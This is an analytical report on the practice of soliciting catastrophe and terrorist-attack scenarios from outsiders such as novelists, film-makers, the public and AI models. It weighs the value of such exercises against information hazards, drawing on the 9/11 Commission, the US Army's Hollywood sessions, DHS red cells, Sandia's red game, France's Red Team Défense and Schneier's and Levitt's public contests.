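# Collecting new catastrophe scenarios from outsiders and AI models without spreading them

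## What is being asked for, and why collecting it is risky

Soliciting catastrophe scenarios means asking people outside the responsible institutions, and more recently AI models, to describe disasters that have not happened. Governments have asked novelists and screenwriters, and others have asked the public or a language model. They hope someone will think of a disaster the experts missed. But a convincing account of how to cause a disaster can also help someone who wants to cause one, so whoever collects the scenarios has to judge which could happen and control who reads them.

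The best-known argument for the practice comes from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the US government. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its final report, identifies four kinds of failure, in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The Commission observed that people don't usually associate imagination with bureaucracies, and recommended finding a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". It thought this would take more than finding one expert who could picture an aircraft as a weapon.

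US officials had considered attacks using hijacked aircraft before 9/11, which complicates the finding of a "failure of imagination". In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide hijacking among a few possible scenarios and judged it unlikely. Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as distracting and too unrealistic. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, also worried about aircraft, but attributed his concern more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined", and that the hard part was developing and testing such scenarios and then acting on them.

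Marisa Katz, writing in The New Republic about Washington's later enthusiasm for thriller writers, saw the same facts as a reason to doubt the remedy. If officials had already imagined the attack, she argued, perhaps the government should pay closer attention to reality. Her argument is only partly right, because the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which was responsible for such analysis, never analysed how an aircraft might be used as a weapon. Whether the idea was new therefore depended on which office was reading it.

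Writing scenarios has since become part of AI regulation. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify in a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's online guide, the *Code of Practice Explorer*.

### Scenarios, outsiders and plausibility

A scenario is a causal story of how a harm could come about, from first step to outcome. Definitions differ in how much story they require. The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon (2010) requires only a hazard, something it affects and the surrounding conditions. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), a study of how generative AI might damage the news, asked contributors for a setting, characters with motives, and a plot. The causal order is the useful part for a defender, because each step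 is a place to interrupt the sequence. A threat model keeps that structure without the plot, setting out who or what could cause a harm, by what means and against what defences.

An outsider is a contributor from outside the profession or institution responsible for the threat, whatever their general expertise. Before 2001, for example, a trial attorney at the Justice Department produced a prescient analysis of an aircraft plot, having taken an interest, apparently unprompted, in the legal problems of shooting down an American plane. A red team is a group that thinks or acts as an adversary to expose weaknesses. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) extends the term to any independent, structured challenge to an organisation's plans and assumptions.

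Plausibility concerns whether each step of a scenario could happen given what is known. Probability concerns how likely the whole is. A worked example from DHS shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone attempts an attack, a 10 per cent chance that the guards fail to stop it and a 30 per cent chance that the security equipment fails as well. If the two safeguards fail independently, the probability of a successful attack is

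0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0015,

or 0.15 per cent. No step in that chain is far-fetched, and every further step that might not happen lowers the product again.

When the threat is a person, the hardest factor to estimate is usually whether they will attempt an attack, since that depends on motive. The FAA analysts accepted that a suicide hijacking could happen, but they misjudged the motive. They assumed that hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, which a suicide attack would make impossible.

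### New to whom?

Every request for scenarios asks for something new. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. Threats need a different division, based on who finds them new. A scenario can be new to the asker, to the defenders (the people who could do something about it) or to possible attackers.

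Novelty to the asker is what a workshop organiser notices, and it is worth little by itself, since the organiser may simply be ill-informed. A scenario has value when it is new to the defenders, or at least to those among them who have the power to act. It is dangerous when it is new to possible attackers. These two properties vary separately:

| | Attackers already know it | Attackers do not know it |
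|---|---|---|
| **Defenders already know it** | Little to gain or lose | Publication mainly helps attackers |
| **Defenders do not know it** | Much to gain at little risk | Much to gain, but only if it stays in the right hands |

The September 11 plot belongs at the bottom left. Al Qaeda already had the idea, so a wide warning would have revealed little. The founding case for soliciting scenarios was therefore unusually safe to share, which makes it a poor guide to scenarios that no attacker has thought of yet.

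*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the danger of a piece of information depends on who might misuse it and what they could work out unaided. Defenders can share easily discovered ideas widely if the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, because those adversaries probably have them already. If the likely adversaries are many and unskilled, even an easy idea can be risky to publish, since many of them would not have found it themselves. The danger comes from uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that a tool or piece of information provides. The paper compares a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the piece that is hardest to find gives the most uplift, and any one piece matters less while many others remain unknown.

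### Information hazards

The general name for this problem is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The word "true" matters here because a scenario whose steps would fail in practice gives an attacker little to work with. Screeners look for scenarios in which each step would work, and that same property makes a scenario hazardous.

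Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and four of the forms bear directly on scenarios.

- An idea hazard needs no details. The thought that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer requires, and the mere demonstration that a thing is possible can set others to work on it.
- A data hazard lies in the specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
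- An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces what Bostrom calls "a vast search task", and any sign of which ways are most potent shortens the search. Lewis and colleagues give a historical case: when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own.
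- A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. A firm's rivals may imitate the way it organises itself, and a person may pick up habits from a bad role model without noticing.

A scenario can carry all four hazards at once. Its premise is an idea, its details are data, choosing it over other scenarios draws attention to it, and its plot is a sequence of steps someone could imitate. Bostrom also notes that vivid description can trigger reactions that dry prose does not, which is a reason for care with contributors who write vividly for a living.

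Even so, Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. He also warns that clumsy suppression backfires. *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Almost any fact can help somebody do harm, so practitioners need a higher threshold for action. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, keeps Bostrom's definition but applies its strictest scrutiny only to information that someone could turn into a significant and broad threat with little or no modification.

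### The five steps of a solicitation

Any solicitation has five steps: somebody writes a brief, contributors generate scenarios, screeners sort them, analysts test those that pass, and the organiser decides what to disclose and to whom.

The brief limits which scenarios people submit. Kieslich and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research that what people uncover depends on what they ask, which depends on who they are. Participants in a pilot of their own brief had trouble imagining characters unlike themselves, so the final version gave each group a main character from its own walk of life. Expert inquiries can also be too narrow, with worse consequences. A US commission on aviation security, set up under Vice President Al Gore after an airliner crashed in 1996, consulted experts inside and outside government but concentrated on bombs placed aboard aircraft and never mentioned suicide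 hijacking. A public request for ways to attack one named kind of target also reveals what worries the asker, which is an attention hazard before anybody has replied.

People who generate scenarios are often prone to fixation, the tendency of new ideas to copy features of familiar or recently seen examples. Their scenarios may also reveal more about themselves than about any enemy, and Steve Simon, a former National Security Council official, told The New Republic that such exercises are "like Rorschach tests", in which people project their anxieties onto a blot. Katz added that the fewer facts participants have, the more likely imagination is to mislead them and draw resources from bigger risks. The typical result is what the security writer Bruce Schneier calls a "movie-plot threat", a vivid and highly specific attack story that attracts attention out of proportion to its likelihood. This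 objection is strong against treating scenarios as forecasts of what an enemy will do, but weaker when defenders are looking for holes in their own defences, about which they have plenty of facts.

New scenarios are also hard to contain once people have thought of them. The organiser of a closed session, such as those held with Hollywood writers in 2001, can limit who takes part but cannot make participants forget an idea. Bostrom observes that people who get a good idea are tempted to share it.

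Screeners have to judge both plausibility and hazard, usually with many entries to get through. Even in their harmless study of AI and the news, Kieslich and colleagues removed almost a quarter of the 156 scenarios, 20 as off-topic and 17 as probably machine-written or rushed. Clarke testified that before 2001 there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorist threats, so one about a suicide hijacking would have looked like just another speculative theory. With that many entries, screeners make the same mistake as NORAD's planners and discard a sound scenario because it seems unrealistic. Good screening also creates a hazard, because a ranked file of the best entries would be more useful to a thief than any single entry. Lewis and colleagues recommend judging the hazard before the work begins, when the organiser can still change the brief.

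The 9/11 Commission thought testing was the step the government had neglected most. Analysts had spent decades developing methods against surprise attack: thinking through how an enemy might strike, identifying telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collecting intelligence on those signs, and preparing defences. The Commission judged that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". It believed a red team working through the aircraft scenario would soon have noticed that the attackers' main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. That would have made flight training a sign worth watching for. Reports of suspicious flight students reached officials in the summer of 2001, but had no effect on warning because nobody had set the system to look for them.

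A test can also expose a problem without leading to a solution. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise about a hijacked business jet. It showed that there was no mechanism for getting the president's orders to fighter pilots in time, but the participants reached no clear resolution. Testing also adds detail to a scenario, and the more thorough the testing, the more detail analysts add, so their own work can turn an idea hazard into a data hazard.

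An organiser who discloses too much may equip an attacker, while one who discloses too little leaves defenders unprepared. The 9/11 Commission thought that a secret briefing to President Clinton in December 1998 about a possible hijacking might have led to lasting changes in airport security if more people had seen it. Late changes of mind are especially harmful, since a public quarrel over whether to release a finding draws attention to it. Lewis and colleagues propose disclosing in whatever way most favours defenders over attackers. One way to attempt this is tiered access, in which only vetted people can see the more hazardous parts of a finding.

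### Why nobody can run a direct trial

Catastrophes are too rare to measure the effect of soliciting scenarios by comparing places that do it with places that don't. For the same reason, DHS notes, past frequencies generally cannot give a precise probability for something like a catastrophic terrorist attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a country faces a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and that a good solicitation halves it. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance, 80 per cent power), researchers would need roughly 4,700 country-years of observation with solicitations and as many without. With a hundred countries in each group, that would take 47 years, and the threats and defences would have to stay the same throughout.

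Single cases are also hard to interpret, because when no attack comes, an observer cannot easily tell whether a new defence deterred an attack or nobody had planned one. Researchers could not ethically measure the danger by releasing hazardous scenarios to see who used them.

Each kind of available evidence therefore covers a different step in the process. Participants and organisers have described what happened in particular sessions. Experimenters have measured how original or plausible people's and models' ideas are. Their experiments are well controlled, but they usually use harmless tasks and never measure prevention. Other researchers have traced how attackers picked up ideas, or recorded what scientists did when they found something dangerous. Comparisons of old exercises and forecasts with later events come closest to answering the real question, but they are prone to hindsight bias.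 The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom the Commission quotes on Pearl Harbor, observed that it is far easier to tell relevant signals from irrelevant ones after the attack has happened. A fair comparison also has to count the scenarios that never came true, which are much harder to find than the few that did because they have been forgotten.

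## Reports of closed sessions with writers and other outsiders

Nearly all public information about closed sessions comes from people who organised or attended them, and the sponsors have kept most of the scenarios secret. These accounts describe who came, what the sponsor asked for, how the work went and, occasionally, what readers did with the results. The best-documented programmes are the US Army's meetings with film-makers in 2001, two efforts for the Department of Homeland Security, and a French programme that ran from 2019 to 2023. A weapons laboratory's report on a 2003 exercise includes practical detail missing from the other accounts.

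### Film-makers and the US Army in October 2001

A. Michael Andrews II, then the Army's chief scientist, had the idea of consulting Hollywood. In TheWrap's *Inside the Pentagon’s Secret Post-9/11 Summit With Hollywood A-Listers*, published twenty years later, he said that official science boards were already studying the usual adversaries. He wanted plot lines that might expose a weakness nobody on those boards would look for. The Army already had a suitable venue in the Institute for Creative Technologies, which the University of Southern California had set up under a five-year, $45 million Army contract awarded in 1999. People from film and video games helped build training simulations for soldiers there.

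About 30 film-makers took part, including the directors Oliver Stone and David Fincher and the television producer Dick Wolf. James Korris, the institute's creative director, attended both meetings and gave TheWrap a list of 21 names. Many had made thrillers, crime series or war films, but the list also includes the director of *Grease*. Everyone signed a non-disclosure agreement. The first meeting ran from about 7 p.m. until shortly before midnight, and the group met again a few weeks later. Korris recalled that they spent much of the first evening discussing Osama bin Laden's personality and motives, which he compared to developing a character. They also pitched plots, which Korris wrote down and turned into a report.

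Steven de Souza, who wrote *Die Hard*, described the brief to the BBC in March 2002. According to BBC News' *Hollywood*, participants first received newly declassified intelligence about what al-Qaeda had been working on. The Pentagon then asked for "off-the-wall ideas", explaining that its own people thought the way they had been trained to. De Souza would have considered the exercise a success if it produced one idea or vulnerability the Pentagon would not have found alone. Robert Baer, a former CIA officer, called the exercise "idiotic" and said the Pentagon should be finding ways to penetrate terrorist groups.

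Korris and Andrews took the report to Washington and briefed Wayne Downing, the deputy national security adviser responsible for combating terrorism. Downing was polite, but Andrews does not think he asked a single question, and Korris never learned what he did with the report, which is still secret. Korris told TheWrap that he thought several of the ideas "ended up in films". He named no film, so this is only an organiser's guess, but *Lights! Cameras! Attack! Hollywood Enlists*, published in The Nation in late 2001, quoted a participant who said the film-makers were not displeased to hear one another's pitches. If Korris is right, cinema audiences have seen some of the ideas, though it is not known whether they reached anyone who could defend against them.

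TheWrap is also wrong to claim that nobody who attended ever talked. The trade paper Variety broke the story on 8 October 2001, within days of the first reported meetings. Fox News' *Army Looks to Hollywood for Scenarios*, which relayed Variety's article, named several participants, identified an Army brigadier general as the group's head and reported two teleconferences with the Pentagon. Korris had told Variety that the meetings were continuing. According to Miami New Times' *Reel War*, news outlets across the country picked up the story within hours, Army officials pressed the institute's staff to stop giving journalists their surnames, and the institute was furious that the press had identified unpaid volunteers without warning. De Souza's television interview followed five months later.

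The press reported the group's existence, its purpose and some of its guests' names. None of these reports describes a plot that the group came up with, so the agreements seem to have protected the content of the sessions much better than the fact that they took place. News of the sessions was a small attention hazard, because readers could learn from it that the Army was short of ideas about what might come next.

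The institute first denied a connection with 9/11. Its spokeswoman told ABC News on 10 October (*Government Consults Brains Behind Die Hard, MacGyver*) that the meeting "was not a reaction to the recent events" and that there had been similar ones before. The denial is hard to reconcile with Andrews's account that the attacks gave him the idea, or with Variety's description of the task, quoted in the Los Angeles Business Journal, as brainstorming possible targets and schemes and offering solutions. Another institute official told ABC News that "the group looking at counterterrorism" was an extension of two years' work, thereby acknowledging that such a group existed.

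The accounts also disagree on basic facts. De Souza remembered three days of sessions with about two dozen people, while TheWrap reported two evenings, weeks apart, with about 30. Variety named two screenwriters as participants who are not on Korris's list. The teleconferences may have been separate from the workshops, and memories fade over twenty years. With this much doubt about who attended, outsiders have little hope of finding out how good the plots were.

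### The Analytic Red Cell and SIGMA

The Department of Homeland Security held meetings of this kind regularly. *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009), a blog post summarising a Washington Post article from June 2004, describes those run by its Analytic Red Cell office. The office typically gathered about 20 people in leased rooms near Washington for a day and divided them into small groups, each with its own question. Guests included futurists, philosophers, programmers, a pop musician and a thriller writer. One question was how terrorists might target a forthcoming international summit. Another was why they had not struck the United States since September 2001, which required guests to explain the enemy's behaviour rather than devise an attack plan.

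The Red Cell's reports went to intelligence analysts in several agencies, who compared them with information about actual threats. Most of the reports carried a note describing them as "alternative assessments" meant to provoke thought. The Hollywood group had no such regular readers and no known procedure for checking its plots.

Brad Meltzer, a thriller writer, gave The New Republic a first-hand account of a session in 2004. His group included a chemist, a psychologist, a Secret Service officer and intelligence staff. Officials assigned them a target, and Meltzer proposed the craziest attack he could think of. The Secret Service officer would then point to a weaker spot in the security, and the chemist would explain why Meltzer's chemical was a poor choice.

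When a step in a scenario wouldn't work, the specialists could correct it immediately. This made the scenarios more plausible and therefore more dangerous, and everyone in the room, including the novelist, heard the corrections.

Two terrorism researchers objected to the assumptions behind such sessions. Marc Sageman turned down invitations because, he said, participants "usually have overactive imaginations". Fawaz Gerges, who had interviewed convicted terrorists, thought the exercises credited terrorists with too much strategy. One man imprisoned for a leading part in the assassination of the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat had told him that the plot was amateurish and its success a miracle. A scenario that a chemist and a Secret Service officer have refined may therefore be plausible but unlikely. In September 2005, Schneier (2005), in *Terrorists and Hurricanes*, mocked a departmental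 paper on how terrorists might exploit a hurricane, calling it another movie-plot threat.

Homeland Security also consulted SIGMA, a group of science-fiction writers who advise the US government without pay. ASIS International's *The Future of Threat Predictions* traces the group to 1992, when Arlan Andrews, an engineer and writer on a fellowship at the White House science office, decided that panels at science-fiction conventions were closer to reality than the government's forecasters. He first recruited nine writers, all with doctorates, so that officials would take them seriously. The group later grew to 35 members and stopped requiring doctorates. Its clients have included the Defense Department, NASA and intelligence agencies that Andrews is not allowed to name.

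A government can evidently have a panel of imaginative outsiders available and not ask them about the threat that matters. SIGMA had existed for nine years when al-Qaeda attacked, but nobody seems to have been using it. *Sci fi writers join war on terror*, an online repost of a newspaper story, reports that before Homeland Security called on the group, it had last met in the late 1990s, to discuss what a post-nuclear age might look like.

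Members may not discuss their government work, so the public can judge them only by what they say elsewhere. On a panel at a homeland security conference, the novelist Greg Bear warned of economic warfare and of a drought that would drive far more people towards the US border. Officials could plan for such a drought. Another novelist, Michael Swanwick, saw a 50-50 chance that somebody could crash a space shuttle into a major city. His scenario was more spectacular, but he gave no basis for the probability, and NASA retired the shuttles in 2011. ASIS International defends the writers by listing inventions that first appeared in science fiction, such as satellites and mobile phones. The list would be stronger evidence if it came with a count of the imagined inventions that nobody ever built.

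### Inside a session: Sandia's red game

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons for the US government, published an unusually full account of how to run such an event. *Red Gaming in Support of the War on Terrorism* (Moore, Whitley and Craft, 2004) describes a game that Sandia staged in Albuquerque in July 2003 with money from an intelligence research programme. Most of the players came from laboratories, intelligence agencies and the military, so the game is better evidence about the format than about the value of writers or other amateurs.

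Sandia wanted the scenarios for a computer tool it called the Hypothesizer. An analyst would enter a piece of intelligence, and the tool would suggest which plots it might belong to and what other evidence to look for. The tool needed many plots, each detailed enough to show what traces every step would leave.

Guests learned from the invitation that they would help develop plausible terrorist scenarios, and that the meetings would be classified Secret because of what they might produce. Sandia had therefore decided how to handle the results before anyone had come up with an idea. Lewis and colleagues later recommended making that decision at the same stage.

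There were five teams. Two red teams played terrorist cells planning to attack the same target by different means. A team of intelligence analysts followed their planning and worked out what traces each action might leave, such as a record or a report. The analysts mixed some of these clues with irrelevant ones and passed them to a fourth team, three people in another building, two of them junior analysts. This team knew nothing about the plots and had to reconstruct them. The fifth team ran the game, carried messages, took notes and watched how the players came up with ideas.

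The red teams began by inventing the members of their cells and agreeing on ground rules. They then outlined a strategy and filled in the details. On the third afternoon the organisers introduced unexpected events to see whether the plans would still work and to elicit other ways of carrying out each step. The planning took about half a day longer than scheduled.

The organisers judged both plans plausible and workable, although many parts were less detailed than they wanted. The isolated analysts identified one of the two plots but got stuck on the other, partly because they lacked the tools and technical expertise to interpret the clues. The test was loose, because the clue writers had to invent some details when the red teams ran late, and they also answered the isolated analysts' questions. It was still a better check than any known from the Hollywood or Red Cell sessions, because it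 tested whether someone who did not know the scenario could recognise it from the evidence.

Dominant members did much of the talking, and the organisers moved one player out of a red team to get more participation from the rest. Players soon slipped into roles that matched their own personalities or jobs. They also planned like Western professionals, with a clear hierarchy and close attention to security. Cultural experts at the game thought that a real cell would start with people it trusted, often relatives, and choose a plan to suit their skills, whereas the red teams had started with a plan and then looked for the skills. This criticism from within the exercise is close to Gerges's objection.

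Secrecy slowed the work. One person, who also had other duties, had to check every printout before the players could see it, so documents piled up. Each team had only one computer with internet access, and staff later extracted the search histories by hand. The notetakers were worn out by the end of each day.

Sandia put the full plans in classified appendices. The public report reproduces the invitation, the players' instructions and the observers' comments. Its abstract also names the target and the kind of weapon each team chose, so in Bostrom's terms Sandia published the idea but withheld the data.

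Players thought the game had produced better scenarios than desk analysis would have, mainly because it created a sense of urgency, but nobody had done the desk analysis. Moore and colleagues also suggested a later game in which people would plan outside their own fields, which would have come closer to testing what non-experts contribute. They noted that national security bodies regularly explored terrorist scenarios, but the results tended to stay with whoever had produced them.

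### France's Red Team Défense

The French armed forces ministry built its programme around science-fiction writers and gave soldiers and scientists separate jobs. The call for tenders, reproduced in Theatrum Belli's *Lancement de l’appel public à la concurrence*, was for "futuristic and disruptive" scenarios to help defence innovation. The ministry's innovation agency led the project with the general staff and the directorates for procurement and strategy, and Université PSL in Paris recruited and managed the writers. According to a record of the Assemblée nationale, there were about ten of them, including scriptwriters and illustrators. Their task was to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), two of the organisers, write that the ministry looked so far ahead because military equipment takes a long time to develop and attempts to foresee the future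 are often wrong.

*Le programme Red Team de l’armée française* (Michaud, 2025) describes how the work was divided among teams named after colours. The red team wrote the stories. A purple team of scientists made them more credible, and a blue team of officers tested them against military experience and worked out what they would mean for the armed forces. A black team handled organisation and publicity. Marie Roussie, a researcher on the black team, said that the writers' job was to frighten military experts into solving unfamiliar problems, not to make forecasts, which a department of the ministry already did. Nicolas Minvielle, who worked with the writers, described the job as playing the villains in stories that the French forces lose. The writers could not use aliens, because the general staff would not have paid for such stories.

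Some ministry officials objected to spending money on what they called "Mickeys", meaning cartoons, and many of the writers whom the programme's founder, Emmanuel Chiva, first approached were hostile to the army. The innovation agency says the writers had almost total freedom, but Michaud reports that they had to press the military repeatedly for permission to write about space, which later became the subject of one of their last two public scenarios.

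The programme published eight scenarios over four seasons, including a pilot "season 0". They include a stateless pirate nation attacking a spaceport, a society split into isolated virtual realities, and an implant that gives civilians instant military skills. The two stories in the second season took more than a year's work, according to Université PSL's *Red Team Defense announces Season 2 scenarios*.

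Michaud writes that most of the programme's fiction remains classified. In April 2021 Chiva, then head of the innovation agency, announced that even that year's topics were secret. Sprenger reported for Defense News that Chiva gave two reasons. The ministry did not want to expose its vulnerabilities, and it did not want to give its opponents ideas. The first reason concerns an attention hazard, so keeping only the stories secret would not have been enough. The ministry still wanted an audience for the programme and released two stories a year.

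Michaud finds earlier sources for many of the technologies in the public scenarios. Arthur C. Clarke had written about a space elevator in 1979, and the virtual realities resemble those in a 1992 novel by Neal Stephenson. The organisers knew about this lack of originality, which experiments have also found among science-fiction writers. Minvielle collected film clips for "detox" sessions meant to free the writers from American imagery. Michaud still credits the writers with adapting familiar inventions to military problems. That seems fair, because a defender needs to know what an enemy could do with a technology, whether or not it is new. The classified scenarios may be more or less original than the public ones.

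The writers became less like outsiders over time. Michaud cites a study that followed the participants for more than a year, in which one writer said in April 2022, "I speak their language now". Some feared they were losing the distance needed to propose discordant ideas, while others felt they still knew too little about the armed forces. Both worries are reasonable, because military briefings help writers produce plausible scenarios but also teach them to think like the people who hired them.

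Michaud is broadly sympathetic to the programme but sees two dangers. Too many imagined threats could mislead the general staff or waste its time, and a story about the worst case could give ideas to a future dictator. Michaud also suggests that the published scenarios may be decoys meant to deceive enemies about the army's real priorities.

The political scientist Eric Sangar is more critical. In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* (2025), he argues that the public stories promote the army itself. In the story about virtual realities, civilian institutions are powerless and the army steps in to reunite the country. The book of first-season scenarios became a bestseller, and major news outlets praised the project. Sangar fears that such stories make the public readier to accept a larger political role for the armed forces. Sales and press coverage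 show that the stories reached people, but not that they changed anyone's mind. Michaud also notes that the French army is in difficulty in most of the stories. This weakens the claim that they promote the army, although stories about a struggling army could support a case for more funding.

The third season ended in June 2023 with an event at the Banque de France, whose governor said that the bank's experts had worked with the writers on future economic conflicts. Those scenarios are not public. Université PSL called the stories presented that evening the final ones, while the Ministère des Armées said that an "exploratory phase" had ended and promised a permanent version from 2024. The successor, RADAR, followed in autumn 2024. The ministry's *Anticipation stratégique* (2024) presents it as continuing and enlarging the experiment.

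RADAR gives more time to analysis, the stage that the 9/11 Commission thought the US government had neglected. The Agence de l'innovation de défense's *Bilan d'activités 2024* describes it as a club of ministry staff, industrialists and other civilians who start from a single scenario, in which a bacterium destroys the world's plastic, and work through its effects on French industry and people's health.

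### Use, cost and the missing comparison

These programmes attracted people easily. Busy film-makers worked for the US Army without pay, and more volunteered after the leak, according to the institute's spokesman. None of the accounts gives a full budget, but the time required varied widely. A typical Red Cell session used about 20 person-days, not counting preparation, while the French writers took over a year to produce two public stories. Working with classified material also requires secure computers and cleared staff, and causes delays.

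There is less evidence that anyone used the results. Downing received his report in silence. Intelligence analysts read the Red Cell's papers, but no account describes a defence that changed because of one. The French innovation agency says its scenarios gave defence planners a basis for discussion and spread a spirit of innovation, and Michaud says President Emmanuel Macron consults them. The ministry's decision to fund a successor shows that it liked the programme, but the publicity alone could have been the reason.

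None of the accounts shows that outsiders found a threat the experts had missed. To establish that, an organiser would have to record the experts' own ideas before the session, then ask judges who did not know the source of each scenario to pick out those that were new and workable. No published account describes such a comparison. Korris said that some of the Hollywood plots were common sense and others "a little more obscure", but an idea that was obscure to a former television producer may have been familiar at the Pentagon. Sponsors also have most reason to hide scenarios that are both new and workable, so the public record would look much the same whether these sessions had produced several or none.

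## Open calls to the public for catastrophe ideas

An open call usually leaves a better public record than a closed session, because the organiser has to publish the question and sometimes publishes the answers. Bruce Schneier launched a Movie-Plot Threat Contest on his blog in April 2006. In August 2007 the economist Steven Levitt, co-author of *Freakonomics*, asked readers of the book's blog how they would attack if they were terrorists. OpenAI ran its Preparedness Challenge from October to December 2023.

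| | Schneier, 2006 | Levitt, 2007 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request** | The most unlikely but still plausible terrorist attack | How a terrorist with limited resources could cause the most fear | The most unique but still probable catastrophic misuse of four AI products |
| **Reward** | Undecided even after the contest | None offered | $25,000 in credits for each of up to ten winners, and a possible job |
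| **Response** | 892 comments | Almost 600 comments | Hundreds of entries |
| **Who saw the answers** | Anyone | Anyone | OpenAI, which published nine titles |

The calls differ in threat, audience and period as well as wording, so the cause of a difference in the answers is rarely certain. The response figures also measure different things. A blog comment, for example, may be a plot, a joke or a complaint, and Levitt received a great many complaints.

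### Schneier's case against planning for particular plots

Schneier (2005) had already made the argument behind the contest in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, which says that defending against a specific plot "only works if we guess right". If a government spends billions protecting subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money, and the new defences may have pushed the attackers towards buses. Schneier wanted more spending on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot is. He thought officials protected specific targets instead because voters reward visible measures, and because anyone who failed to protect the next target would have to explain why.

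In a comment on Schneier's (2007) post about the novelists advising Homeland Security, a reader who signed as FP gave rough figures for the cost of blocking the plots novelists invent. If 100 novelists supply one plot each and each plot costs $1 million to prevent, the government can block them all for $100 million, but the same novelists will then think of 100 more.

To extend FP's example, suppose the government can block only ten of 100 equally damaging plots. It would stop 10 per cent of attacks if attackers picked a plot at random and stuck to it, but none if they could see the defences and switch freely. Real attackers are somewhere in between, since switching takes time and, as Schneier accepted, some targets are more attractive than others.

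Schneier ran the contest to show how many plots there are. In *The Scariest Terror Threat of All* (Schneier, 2006), he wrote that he almost didn't want to choose a winner because "the real point is the enormous list". His final count was 892 comments, which he printed on 195 double-sided pages. The winning plot combined a method he called a cliché with a target he found inspired.

The entries were less varied than you might expect from their number. Most described attacks on basic infrastructure, single spectacular events, or simple attacks that continue for a long time. Several were larger versions of a real attack from a few years earlier. *Announcing* (2006), Schneier's invitation to enter, mentioned an attack on a famous sporting event as an example of a weak plot. He later listed the same event among the targets in the entries. Entrants may have fixated on his example, although they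 would probably have thought of such an obvious target anyway.

About three weeks into the month-long contest, Schneier reported in *Movie Plot Threat Contest* that he had received emails from people who thought their ideas were too terrifying to post, some of whom wouldn't describe them to him privately either. A public comment thread therefore doesn't restrain most contributors, and it loses some ideas from the people who worry most about information hazards.

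Other emails accused Schneier of helping terrorists. He answered that good ideas for attacks are "a dime a dozen" and that execution is the hard part. The contest is reasonable evidence that people can invent plots easily, but nobody tested whether the plots would work. His main evidence that execution is hard was that terrorism had been rare, though he accepted that intelligence and investigation had made attacks harder. His answer also fits the low-tech plots better than it fits a field such as biology, where a technical insight can make execution easier.

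Two of Schneier's readers replied to his argument by suggesting how movie plots could be useful. One, commenting as cjc on Schneier's *Coast Guard Solicits Hollywood to Help with Movie Plot Threats* (2006), agreed that nobody should build a response plan around a particular plot, but said that once a general plan exists, plots from people who had no part in writing it are a good way to test it. Another, commenting as Stephen Dedalus, thought plots could be useful if they reliably exposed points of failure common to many attacks. He added that formal threat assessments look for the same thing, so analysts should examine the creative ideas as strictly as any others.

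In the example of 100 plots, suppose that 40 depend on the same weakness and that removing it costs $10 million. Blocking ten plots separately costs the same, but removing the weakness stops 40 per cent of the attackers who stick to their plans. Attackers who switch freely can still use the other 60 plots. Reading many plots together can therefore improve a defence considerably, but only emergency response and the other general measures Schneier favoured would help against all 100.

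A third reader, bzelbob, suggested that the next contest should name a single target, so that people could look for a cheap defence against many attacks on it, such as a stronger cockpit door. The idea is sensible for a closed session, but in public it would draw attention to the target. Schneier narrowed his second contest, in 2007, in a different way, by asking for a plot that would force airport security to ban some everyday item. He wanted to show how attackers change methods after every ban. The contest drew 334 comments. Schneier told entrants that the write-up was critical because the best entries the year before had been the most entertaining. A defender looking for workable scenarios would not want to judge them by how entertaining they are.

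Schneier (2009), in *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security*, argued that the more far-fetched attacks people imagine, the more they overestimate the danger, because the latest and most vivid ideas come to mind most easily. He started from experiments on software projects, where more risk analysis made engineers more optimistic. He reasoned that imagining terrorist plots would have the opposite effect, but nobody had tested that. He also softened his earlier position slightly, writing that brainstorming scenarios could lead to new insights, provided nobody relied on it too heavily.

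### Levitt's question to newspaper readers

Levitt's post appeared on the day The New York Times began hosting the Freakonomics blog. He described his own ideas, then asked readers for better ones and suggested that posting them "could be a form of public service". *New York Times Movie-Plot Threat Contest* (Schneier, 2007) quotes his reasoning that far more opponents of terrorism than terrorists read the blog. Making ideas public, he argued, would let the people fighting terrorism prepare.

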